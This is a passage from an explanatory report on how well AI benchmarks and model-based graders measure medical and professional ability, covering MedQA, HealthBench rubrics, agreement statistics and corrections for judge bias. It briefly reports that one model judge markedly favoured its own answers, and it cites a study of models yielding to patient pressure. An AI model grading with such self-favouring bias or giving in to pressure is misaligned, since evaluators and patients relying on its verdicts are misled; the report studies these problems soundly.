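4. Decision leads from that ability to a use.

Fidelity supports the scoring inference, while coverage and transfer bear mainly on extrapolation.

### One medical benchmark, inference by inference

MedQA is a set of multiple-choice questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Each question describes a patient and asks for something such as the diagnosis or the right drug. Alaa and colleagues found that MedQA was the most frequently used benchmark in the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. Researchers often take a high score as evidence that a model "encodes medical knowledge".

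Scoring is MedQA's strongest inference. A program compares the letter the model chose with the answer key, so a score is wrong only if the key is mistaken or the program misreads the reply.

A benchmark score generalises only if the benchmark has enough questions and they are a fair sample. With 1,000 questions, a score of 71% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. But that margin assumes the model was not trained on the questions, and MedQA's may have been in the training data because they are public. Every model that Alaa and colleagues tested also did worse when given more answer options, so the score depends partly on the number of wrong options.

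One study tested extrapolation from MedQA to patient records from a large academic medical centre. For each MedQA question, it took the correct drug or diagnosis and found ten notes in which a doctor had included it in the assessment and plan. It then measured how often each model reached the doctor's decision, both across all the notes and on those matched to exam questions the model had answered correctly.

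| Model | Correct on MedQA | Correct on hospital notes | Correct on notes matching exam questions it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

If the exam predicted the hospital decisions perfectly, the last column would be close to 100%. Instead, a correct exam answer raised a model's expected accuracy on the matching notes by 1 to 14 points. Alaa and colleagues call the correlation between the exam and the notes modest, but the rank correlation across these seven models is about zero. Llama 3, second from bottom on the exam, did best on the notes.

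Some of this gap may come from the experiment itself. Two patients with the same diagnosis can pose very different problems, so a note and its matching exam question may share little beyond the diagnosis. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the notes. The notes also record what a doctor decided, which may have been wrong. The models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to systems in use in 2026, though a hospital could repeat the test on a current one. Other results suggest that the content really does differ. MedQA has disproportionately many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment, and the notes contain many more medical concepts, often irrelevant to the decision.

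Doing well on the notes would not make a model ready for every use. A hospital choosing between two models for a pilot only needs to know which is better. Before letting a model prescribe, it needs to know how often the model will be wrong and how badly. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* compares a score that guides development to a compass and a score that justifies trust in a system to a certificate. A benchmark can be good for one of these purposes and bad for the other. When researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. In the MedQA experiment, the order changed as well.

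Koyejo adds that a company can run a pilot before it commits, while a regulator often needs public evidence in advance. The European Union's AI Act already uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025).

### What benchmark designers leave undone

Few benchmarks have undergone a test like the one on hospital notes. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for how well their designers had connected the scores to the abilities they claimed to measure. The review started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out unsuitable papers, leaving 522.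 Twenty-nine experts then kept 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

Most of the reviewed papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. For scoring, 81.3% relied at least partly on an exact match with a stored answer, 17.1% on a language model as judge and 13.0% on human ratings. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, though some offered only the designers' suggestion that their version better captured what users wanted. The review excludes benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, such as Cognition's FrontierCode.

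Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon, including what the benchmark leaves out, and measure its components separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon. A model may know the answer and still fail because the test demands a strict output format.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range. An exam that bans calculators uses convenient numbers, so it cannot predict how a model handles awkward ones.
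4. When reusing an older dataset, report its weaknesses and explain any changes.
5. Prepare for contamination, for example by keeping some questions secret.
6. Use statistics to compare models, and report how much subjective ratings vary.
7. Analyse errors to find out whether models fail because they lack the ability under test or for some other reason.
8. Justify construct validity by explaining each choice between the definition and the final claim.

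They apply the list to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They consider it a generally valid measure of school mathematics, but want more clarity when people treat the scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". Models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because some of the originals were in their training data.

### Looking for abilities behind the scores

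*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis (Kearns, 2025), tries to measure convergent and discriminant validity. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other (convergent validity), and the two should correlate more closely with each other than with a test of history trivia (discriminant validity). If every benchmark correlates equally with every other, nobody can tell mathematical ability from a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

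The standard tool is a latent factor model:

x = Lf + e

In the equation x = Lf + e, x is the list of one language model's scores on all the benchmarks, and f is a shorter list of its unobserved abilities. L records how strongly each ability affects the score on each benchmark, and e is the error specific to each benchmark. A statistical program estimates the values that best account for the scores of many language models at once.

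Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 sets of multiple-choice tasks, which ranged from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. In the basic analysis, one dominant ability accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks had in common. This ability rose with model size (R² = 0.47, where 1 would mean that size predicted it perfectly). Kearns suspected that it was mostly a stand-in for size, and built an alternative analysis that explicitly lets size influence the abilities and assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. With this alternative, Kearns found three main abilities, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

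Kearns concludes that including size showed the single general ability to be an illusion. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size gives almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have made most of the difference. On average, the alternative also predicted scores on an unseen task better than an existing method did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

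Even close agreement among benchmarks would show only that they measure something in common. Scores on several medical exams could correlate closely even if all the exams fail to measure what matters on a ward. Checking for this requires comparing the scores with practitioners' judgements, using a measure of agreement.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two doctors mark the same 100 of the hospital's discharge letters on one criterion, and each passes 70. Both pass 60 of the letters and both fail 20, so they agree on 80, a raw agreement of 80%.

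Some of that agreement would occur even if neither had read the letters. Two people who each passed 70% at random would both pass 49% of the letters (0.7 × 0.7) and both fail 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far raters get from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

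A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Kappa depends on how common passes are. If the doctors still agreed on 80 letters but each passed only 50, kappa would be 0.60. If each passed 90, kappa would be −0.11, because chance would give 82% agreement. This makes it hard to compare a kappa from a benchmark that most answers pass with one from a harder benchmark.

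Balanced F1, also called macro F1, scores the grader against a reference rater, separately for passes and fails. For passes, precision is the share of the grader's passes that the reference rater also passed, and recall is the share of the reference rater's passes that the grader also passed. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the example, precision and recall for passes are both 60/70, so F1 is 0.86. For fails they are both 20/30, so F1 is 0.67. Balanced F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 0.76. A grader that passed every letter would agree with a doctor on 70% of them, but its kappa would be 0 and its balanced F1 would be 0.41.

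These numbers mean little without a practitioner baseline, a measure of how often practitioners agree with each other. For their review of benchmarks, Bean and colleagues had experts code a random sample of 46 papers twice. The average kappa across 30 questions was 0.52, on a version of the statistic that sets chance agreement by the number of options. The experts often disagreed even with a detailed list of questions, so small differences between the review's percentages deserve little weight. Doctors who mark medical answers also often disagree, so a grader whose kappa with one doctor is 0.52 may be doing as well as a second doctor would.

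### Why equal scores can hide unequal models

Good agreement between a grader and doctors does not make two models' scores comparable, because the direction of the grader's errors matters as well as their number. Suppose two models each write 100 letters, of which doctors consider 50 good, and the grader agrees with the doctors on 80% of each set. For the first model, the grader fails ten good letters and passes ten bad ones, so the model scores 50%. For the second, it passes 20 bad letters and fails no good ones, so the model scores 70% even though it did no better than the first.

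A general formula needs two error rates. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity (Sp) is the share of bad answers that it fails. If p is the true pass rate, then:

observed pass rate = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

The first term counts good answers that pass, and the second counts bad answers that slip through. Now suppose two models both score 60%. The judge passes 90% of good answers from either model, but it fails 70% of model A's bad answers and only 50% of model B's. With 200 answers from each, the counts are:

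| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers the judge passed | 90 of 100 | 45 of 50 |
| Bad answers the judge passed | 30 of 100 | 75 of 150 |
| Observed pass rate | 60% | 60% |
| True pass rate | 50% | 25% |

A tester who knows the error rates can recover the true rate by rearranging the formula:

p = (observed pass rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The formula gives 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%, for model A and 0.1 / 0.4, or 25%, for model B. The judge might do worse on model B because B's bad answers are longer and more fluent, or because B shares the judge's base model. A tester who measured the error rates only on model A and applied them to both would conclude that the models were equally good. The formula also becomes unstable as Se + Sp approaches 1, because the judge then passes good and bad answers at nearly the same rate.

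*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluations either treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or adjust them with rules of thumb, such as averaging over several prompts. It proposes including the judge's error rates in the estimate and letting those rates differ between kinds of output.

### Correcting a judge with practitioners' labels

A tester can also measure a judge's net error directly. In prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, a judge marks a large number of answers. Practitioners mark a small random sample, which the judge marks too, and the difference between their verdicts corrects the large set:

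corrected rate = judge's rate on the large set + (practitioners' rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge marks 10,000 of model A's answers and passes 60%. Doctors mark another 400, chosen at random, and pass 50%. The judge passes 60% of the same 400. The corrected rate is 60 + (50 − 60), or 50%. On average, this correction removes the judge's bias, whatever its cause, as long as the sample is random and the doctors' labels are right.

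The judge's 10,000 verdicts replace far fewer than 10,000 of the doctors' labels. The doctors' 400 labels alone would give a margin of error of plus or minus 4.9 points. With the error rates assumed for model A, adding the judge's verdicts narrows the margin to 4.4 points, and a refined version of the method, which gives the judge less weight, narrows it to 3.9. Without the judge, the doctors would need about 625 labels to reach that precision, 225 more than they used.

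Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. To see why, suppose a model and a judge each get 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and the judge fails the model whenever their answers differ. At best, the judge is right about all ten questions that the model got wrong. But then its own ten mistakes fall on questions that the model got right, so it fails 20 answers, ten of them wrongly. Its verdicts could save at most 44% of the expert labels. The saving approaches half as both become more accurate, but never exceeds it.

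In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings than the theory allows. The limit matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. It may not apply when the judge has extra help, such as an expert's reference answer, because the judge may then grade more accurately than the model can answer.

A tester who only wants to find the best few candidates can save money by correcting a cheap judge. In the experiments in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), this usually cost less than paying for a frontier model to find the same share of the top candidates. The frontier judge, at about $0.42, was still worth paying for when the goal was to find all of them.

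Choosing between correction methods can introduce its own bias. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) shows that one way of scoring these methods overstates the accuracy of an estimate based only on the labels and understates the accuracy of one that uses no labels.

### When more than one rating is defensible

These corrections all assume that each answer has one right label. Usually several people rate each item, the evaluator combines their ratings into a single "gold label", and the judge that matches the most gold labels is considered the best. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when an item has more than one defensible rating. It compares forced choice, in which a rater must pick one option, with response sets, in which the rater selects every option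 that seems reasonable.

Suppose one of the hospital's letters mentions an "MRI", and the criterion is that the letter avoids jargon. Every doctor thinks either verdict is reasonable, but when they have to choose, 80% say the letter meets the criterion. A judge that passes the letter gets credit for agreeing with the majority, and a judge that fails it loses a point. But if the hospital wants to send back every letter that a doctor could reasonably fail, the judge that failed this one is more useful.

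Guerdan and colleagues separate three causes of variation between raters: they may read the task differently, lose concentration, or differ in how they choose when two options seem reasonable. Only the first reflects what the raters think of the item. In an experiment with five commercial language models as judges of toxic online comments, the usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. Ordinary people disagree about toxicity, and the loss may not be as large for contracts or discharge letters. Guerdan and colleagues also point out that prediction-powered inference relies on the same human labels, so it can have the same problem.

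An evaluator can reduce the problem by asking practitioners to tick every verdict they would accept, or by adding a "maybe" option and explaining when to use it. Someone still has to decide how to handle split cases. A maintainer, for example, has to either accept a change or close the request.

### Validating a grader step by step

The hospital could validate the judge that marks its discharge letters as follows.

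1. **Sample the real work.** The hospital draws letters at random from the patients it actually treats, for every system it wants to compare. Bad letters may be scarce. To estimate a specificity of about 70% to within nine points, the hospital needs about 100 bad letters, and if one letter in ten is bad, that means marking 1,000. It can mark fewer by including extra letters that the judge failed, as long as it also samples letters that the judge passed and weights the two groups back to their true proportions.

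2. **Blind the doctors.** They mark the letters without knowing who or what wrote them or what the judge decided. Because criteria written in advance miss things, as Sadler argued, the doctors first write down their own objections to each letter and see the rubric only afterwards. This also gives the hospital a measure of coverage.

3. **Measure the practitioner baseline.** At least two doctors mark each letter independently, and the hospital compares their agreement with each other to the judge's agreement with each of them. The sample should also include letters that experienced doctors wrote and sent. If the panel rejects 20% of those, a system whose letters it rejects 25% of the time is close to the hospital's present standard.

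4. **Check each criterion separately.** In the earlier example, the judge agreed with doctors on 392 of 400 verdicts. All eight disagreements could concern the list of medicines. If only ten letters had a faulty list, the judge might have missed eight of them and still scored 98% overall. The hospital therefore needs the sensitivity and specificity for each criterion and each system.

5. **Test the judge on newer models.** A newer model may make fewer obvious mistakes, and the ones that remain may be harder for the judge to spot. Its specificity could then fall just as the letters improve. Before comparing a new model with an old one, the hospital has doctors mark a fresh sample of the new model's letters.

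6. **Re-test on a schedule and after every change.** *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that scores for single answers are likely to shift more than comparisons between pairs when the judge model changes. Even an unchanged judge can reverse itself. In one test in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, the judge's probability of preferring the first answer lay between 0.2 and 0.8 for 43% of pairs, so asking again could easily have changed the verdict. The doctors change too. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to assess models' advice on executive decisions, acknowledges that another panel would produce different numbers and that organisers lose access to the original experts over time. The hospital should keep some of the old letters and have each new panel mark them again. If the new doctors mark those letters differently, the hospital has to find out whether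 the standard of care has changed or only the panel before it compares this year's scores with last year's.

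## Agreement studies in medicine and other professional advice

Many researchers have compared automated graders with doctors. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, though it varied with the task, the rubric and the model. Since OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, in May 2025, other researchers have rerun its grader, analysed why its doctors disagreed and adapted its criteria for another country.

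### How HealthBench turns an answer into a score

According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build HealthBench, a benchmark with 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different grading criteria. Each conversation ends with a message from a user, and the model under test writes the reply. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points, with positive points for things a good reply contains and negative points for faults.

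The grader, OpenAI's model GPT-4.1, receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time. It writes a short explanation and marks the criterion true or false. If a criterion has several parts, the reply must satisfy all of them, but it need not include every example that follows "such as". For a negative criterion, "true" means the reply has the fault described. A program then adds up the points for every criterion marked true and divides the sum by the total positive points available. A model's overall score is the average over all conversations, limited to the range 0 to 1.

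In one conversation, a woman with postpartum depression who is breastfeeding and taking the antidepressant sertraline asks whether taking it at a different time of day would leave her less groggy. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) prints five of the 21 criteria in the rubric for this conversation. Suppose one reply suggests an extra cup of coffee and tells her always to see her doctor before changing when she takes the drug. Suppose another also suggests coffee, but tells her to skip a dose when she gets tired and doesn't mention her psychiatrist. The two replies would score as follows on these five criteria.

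| Criterion | Points | Careful reply | Risky reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests splitting or skipping a dose if fatigue builds up | +7 | | +7 |
| Suggests caffeine against drowsiness | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Says that schedule changes always require seeing a healthcare provider first | −8 | −8 | |
| Recommends more caffeine during breastfeeding | −9 | −9 | −9 |
| Recommends a specific change to the dose or its timing without advising her to ask her psychiatrist first | −10 | | −10 |
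| Total | | −12 | −7 |
| Score (total divided by 12) | | −1.00 | −0.58 |

The risky reply gets the higher score. The rubric contradicts itself because it combines criteria from several physicians, who evidently disagreed about the advice. A grader could mark all five criteria exactly as doctors would and still rank the replies in the wrong order.

Hisada and colleagues found this while adapting 79 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan. One of their reviewers objected that a patient who stops an antidepressant on her own risks withdrawal and relapse, so they changed the +7 to −10. That change alone would put the careful reply ahead. They also found a criterion that took eight points off for correct first-aid instructions and another that read, in full, "Uses heavily technical terms like." More than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original benchmark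 and had nothing to do with Japan.

### How closely the grader matches doctors

OpenAI validated the grader on 34 criteria that many conversations share. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, count 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply marked on one criterion. Most cases had two markers. GPT-4.1 reached a balanced F1 of 0.709 against the physicians, and the physicians reached between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the type of conversation. OpenAI concluded that the grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves. (A grader that passed everything would have scored about 0.44.)

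*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical summaries that Google's search engine writes, repeated this check on 3,000 of the cases and got 0.707. So the figure holds up, but it covers only a small part of what the grader does. The study then used GPT-4.1 to mark the summaries on 41,180 HealthBench criteria. Physicians had written 35,028 of these (85%) to each apply to a single conversation, whereas OpenAI's validation used only criteria shared across conversations.

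The physicians were a fairly weak standard. They split on 22.5% of cases, compared with about 35% expected by chance, given that they passed 77% of the replies. Treating every case as if it had two markers gives a kappa of only about 0.36.

Hisada and colleagues tested newer graders. Two physicians marked an existing reply to each of their adapted conversations, and a group that included physician co-authors settled the disagreements. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of the 911 criteria that both had read in the same wording (kappa 0.51). Five models, some run at several settings to make nine graders, then marked the same replies. The researchers also ran graders in English on 52 cases for which OpenAI had published its own physicians' marks.

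| Who was compared with whom | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| Japanese physicians with each other | 0.756 |
| Nine graders with the settled answers | 0.795 to 0.851 |
| The two Japanese physicians with the settled answers | 0.858 and 0.898 |
| OpenAI's physicians with one another, on the 52 cases | 0.728 |
| English-language graders with OpenAI's physicians, on the 52 cases | 0.667 to 0.674 |

Hisada and colleagues report that all nine graders exceeded the agreement between physicians, which was 0.756. But the graders had to match a settled answer, while each physician had to match another physician. Against the settled answers, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, slightly better than the best grader, though these scores are inflated because the physicians' own marks had gone into those answers. On the 52 cases where both graders and physicians had to match individual physicians, the graders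 did worse.

### Why a panel is easier to match than a doctor

A panel's majority verdict contains less individual error than any one member's, so everyone agrees with it more often, including a grader. Suppose each doctor reaches the right verdict on 85% of criteria, a grader reaches it on 80%, and their mistakes are independent. Two doctors agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

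A majority of three doctors is right more often than one doctor is:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.939

The same arithmetic gives the other agreement rates.

| | Agreement with one other doctor | Agreement with the majority of three other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor | 74.5% | 80.7% |
| The grader | 71.0% | 76.4% |

The grader is worse than a doctor in both columns. But an evaluator will make it look better than a doctor by comparing its 76.4% agreement with the panel to doctors' 74.5% agreement with one another.

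The remedy is to judge the doctor and the grader against the same reference. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) comes close to this. Three senior physicians marked a model's replies to 159 items. The researchers then compared each physician with a reference built from the other two, and brought in a fourth physician where those two disagreed. Their rule for accepting the grader is more lenient. The grader passes if its balanced F1 is at least the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% confidence interval includes the physicians' average. A smaller sample widens the interval, so the second condition is easier to meet when there is less evidence about the grader. All the replies also came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the grader may do worse on another model's replies.

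The panel effect cannot explain every favourable result. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), expert panels scored models' work on hospital cases. A second set of human panels and a jury of language models then scored some of the same cases, and both sets of scores were compared with the original panels' scores. The jury's rank correlation with the original panels, where 1 is perfect, was 0.68 for diagnosis and 0.52 for safety, compared with 0.40 and 0.29 for the second human panels. This is good evidence for the jury, although the second panels rescored only 30 cases, compared with 300 for the jury.

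*PatientAgentBench* (2026) also compares a jury of models with individual clinicians, so its agreement rates are comparable to those between two clinicians. The jury's score was within one level of a clinician's 79% to 93% of the time, depending on what they were scoring, compared with 63% to 93% for two clinicians. However, counting scores one level apart as agreement is a lenient standard.

In MedHELM, another medical benchmark, a jury of models agreed with clinicians slightly more than clinicians agreed among themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret this as the result of the automated grader marking more consistently than people do. That consistency is useful because nobody has to average several of the grader's marks to get a stable one. But if the grader always misses the same fault, marking more replies will not correct the error.

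### Juries of models

A panel of doctors outperforms its members because different doctors make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared 92 wrong HealthBench verdicts from one automated judge with three language models' verdicts on the same cases. The models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the paper's baseline of 27.5%. The paper also found that the median verdict of several judges was not significantly more accurate than the best single judge in any of four conditions.

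Pooling several models' judgments can produce less agreement with experts than using a single model. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had medical specialists compare AI tools' answers to questions that had come up in patient care, and had language models make the same comparisons. The models generally agreed with the specialists about the best tool but not about the order of the rest. On a scale from 1 (the same order as the specialists) to −1 (the reverse order), Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.467, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.267 and GPT-5.5, which markedly favored its own answers, averaged −0.200. A jury of models averaged −0.067, well below Gemini alone.

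A unanimous verdict from several judges is more informative than a split one, but it can still be wrong. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judges from different companies decided whether replies were appropriate when important facts about the patient were missing. All four approved 31 of the replies, but two clinicians approved only 74% and 84% of those 31.

Whether a judge looks lenient also depends on which clinician it is compared with. Grok 4.3 approved nine replies that the stricter clinician rejected and rejected two that this clinician approved. It approved five replies that the other clinician rejected and rejected seven that the other clinician approved. If the hospital in the earlier example had only one doctor to check its grader, it could not tell whether the grader was lenient or the doctor was strict.

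*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found that the same judge can be lenient on one set of cases and strict on another. GPT-5 was the most generous of three commercial judges on one set of published cases, but on another, the Landmark Diagnostic Cases, it scored replies 15 points lower than physicians did. The best judge for a given task sometimes agreed with physicians more than physicians agreed with one another. On a set of emergency-room cases, Claude's agreement with physicians was 91%, compared with 88% among physicians. But no single untrained model matched the physicians on all five tasks, so a hospital that validated a judge on emergency cases would have to validate it again for outpatient letters.

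Agreement between AI judges and clinicians also varies by criterion. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Williams and colleagues tested five model judges against clinicians on eleven criteria. The best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of the criteria, and combining the judges into a jury helped little. The paper also cites Shi and colleagues, who collected ratings from more than 400 physicians at several centres on real, anonymised cases and found that these differed substantially from the ratings of matched AI evaluators. For their own benchmark of second opinions, Bokov and colleagues therefore tuned the judge's instructions separately for each criterion, using physicians' ratings on 80 cases and keeping another 30 cases for checking.

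### Training a judge on doctors' marks

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, went beyond tuning the instructions and trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' verdicts. Their benchmark has 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 criteria that a reply either meets or doesn't. Two groups of physicians separately marked 11 models' replies to 250 of the cases, giving 82,500 verdicts per group. The first group had 90 physicians, mostly residents still in training, and the second had 45, mostly attending physicians. The table gives each judge's balanced F1 against each group.

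| Judge | Against the first group | Against the second group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 0.844 | 0.808 |

Agreement between the two groups averaged 0.772, so the trained judge agreed with each group more than the groups agreed with each other. Like AlphaGo, the judge may have learned standards that nobody had written down. It could also have learned these particular physicians' habits. The researchers split the data by model, so the training data contained no replies from the 11 models but may have included the same cases and criteria. The result is encouraging for a benchmark that tests new models on the same cases, but it is weaker evidence of how the judge would do on new cases.

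GPT-5.1, the general model that Zheng and colleagues use for their main scores, was much stricter than the physicians, marking 36.9% of criteria as met compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two physician groups. Replacing it with the trained judge changes the models' scores more than their ranking, and four of the top five models are the same under both judges.

Agreement between the physicians also varied by model, from 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 0.706 for Kimi K2.5, with Claude Opus 4.6 close to the bottom at 0.715. Zheng and colleagues say that the difficult replies were often broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when the patient should seek emergency care. One physician may give credit for an implied warning where another wants it spelled out. Different numbers of physicians marked each model, so some of this variation may come from the markers. Even so, a benchmark's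 overall agreement figure can overstate agreement for some of its models.

### Doctors' own answers

When OpenAI released HealthBench, it claimed that language models "already outperform experts in writing responses to examples tested in our benchmark", as quoted in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Results from ClinConsensus help in interpreting such claims. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians at leading Chinese hospitals to answer 285 of the benchmark's cases and had other physicians mark the answers. The physicians' answers met 34% of the criteria. The 11 models met between 39.6% and 52.1% on the full benchmark, even though GPT-5.1, a strict grader, marked their answers.

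The models may have outscored the doctors because they gave better advice, or because a list of 30 criteria rewards a reply that mentions everything. A doctor writing to a patient usually leaves out what that patient doesn't need. If competent physicians leave two-thirds of the criteria unmet, many of those criteria may describe a thorough written answer rather than acceptable care. Zheng and colleagues say the doctors' average of ten criteria is a reference point for coverage, not a threshold for clinical safety. Deciding between the two explanations would require asking doctors which replies they would be willing to send, or tracking what happened to patients.

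### What disagreement among doctors can mean

Doctors may disagree about a reply because the criterion is vague, the conversation leaves out something they need to know, they hold different views of good care, or one of them misread the reply. Each cause calls for a different remedy, so an agreement figure is much more useful when the study also shows why the doctors disagreed.

Clear questions can produce very high agreement. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read 95 simulated emergency consultations and decided whether the model had given in to the patient's pressure. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.936, and a panel of three model judges agreed with them just as well. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, physicians sorted 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and an AI assistant at the Mayo Clinic into four predefined categories, and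 a model judge reached a kappa of 0.852 with them. These tasks differ from HealthBench in many ways besides the wording of the criteria, so they don't prove that vagueness explains HealthBench's lower figures. High overall agreement can also hide a missed category. The model judges in *SycoEval-EM* never used the label for a model that avoids the issue, which one physician gave to 5.3% of the conversations and the other to 10.5%.

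Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of doctors' disagreement within HealthBench. Differences between criteria accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, so the disagreement was not concentrated in a few badly worded criteria. Evaluative wording went with only very slightly more disagreement. All 34 criteria could still be similarly vague, which comparing them with one another would not reveal. Researchers could test this by rewriting half of the criteria and having doctors mark the same replies again.

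Missing context was easier to detect. Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations according to whether they involved uncertainty and of what kind.

| Type of conversation | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only uncertainty that medicine itself has not resolved | 13.4% |
| Some uncertainty that more information could resolve | 28.0% |

Open medical questions did not divide the doctors, possibly because they agreed that a good reply admits the uncertainty. But when a user hasn't given her age or said how long she has been ill, each doctor has to imagine the patient, and they may imagine different ones. The practical lesson is to put more information into the conversations. However, these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and the conversations with missing information may also differ from the others in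 other ways.

Most of the variation in physicians' verdicts remains unexplained. Differences in overall strictness accounted for 2.4% of it, and no two specialties differed significantly in how often they disagreed. The remaining variation combines consistent differences in how physicians judge particular cases with inconsistency in each physician's own verdicts. HealthBench's data cannot separate the two because no physician marked the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice and, for the borderline diagnosis of atypia, agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

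A study could distinguish noise from real disagreement about medicine by showing some cases to the same doctors again after a few weeks. If they often change their verdicts, the disagreement is mostly noise, and the majority verdict of several doctors is a better standard than any one doctor's. If they repeat their verdicts and still differ from one another when the criterion is clear and the information complete, they probably disagree about medicine. In that case, a grader trained on the majority's verdicts would penalise a defensible minority view.

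### A rubric from another country

Some disagreements between doctors come from where they work. The clearest example in Hisada and colleagues' work is a conversation from Brazil about acute chest pain. Claude Opus 5.5, answering in Japanese, told the user to call 119 for an ambulance, not to drive, and to use the advice line #7119. This is good advice in Japan. Under a rubric that a model had merely translated into Japanese, the reply scored 0.51, because the rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers and deducted points for not telling the patient to take aspirin. Under the adapted rubric, the same reply scored 0.84. None of 54 replies from 18 models met the translated criterion about calling for help, while 48 met the adapted one.

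The error hardly shows in the overall results. Average scores rose by only 0.027 with the adapted benchmark, and the models stayed in roughly the same order. But when the grader marked identical replies under both versions, its verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria whose wording differed. It also changed on 7.3% of the criteria with identical wording, so part of the 17.7% is due to the grader's own inconsistency. The translated rubric would have worked nearly as well as the adapted one for choosing the best model for a Japanese clinic, but anyone using it to find out which advice was wrong, or to train a model, would have penalised correct answers.

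### Other professions

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) asked experts to compare whole pieces of work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, engineering and financial analysis. Experienced professionals set tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and supplied their own finished version. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared a model's version with the human one, without being told which was which, and said which was better or whether they were equally good. The human version gives every comparison a practitioner baseline.

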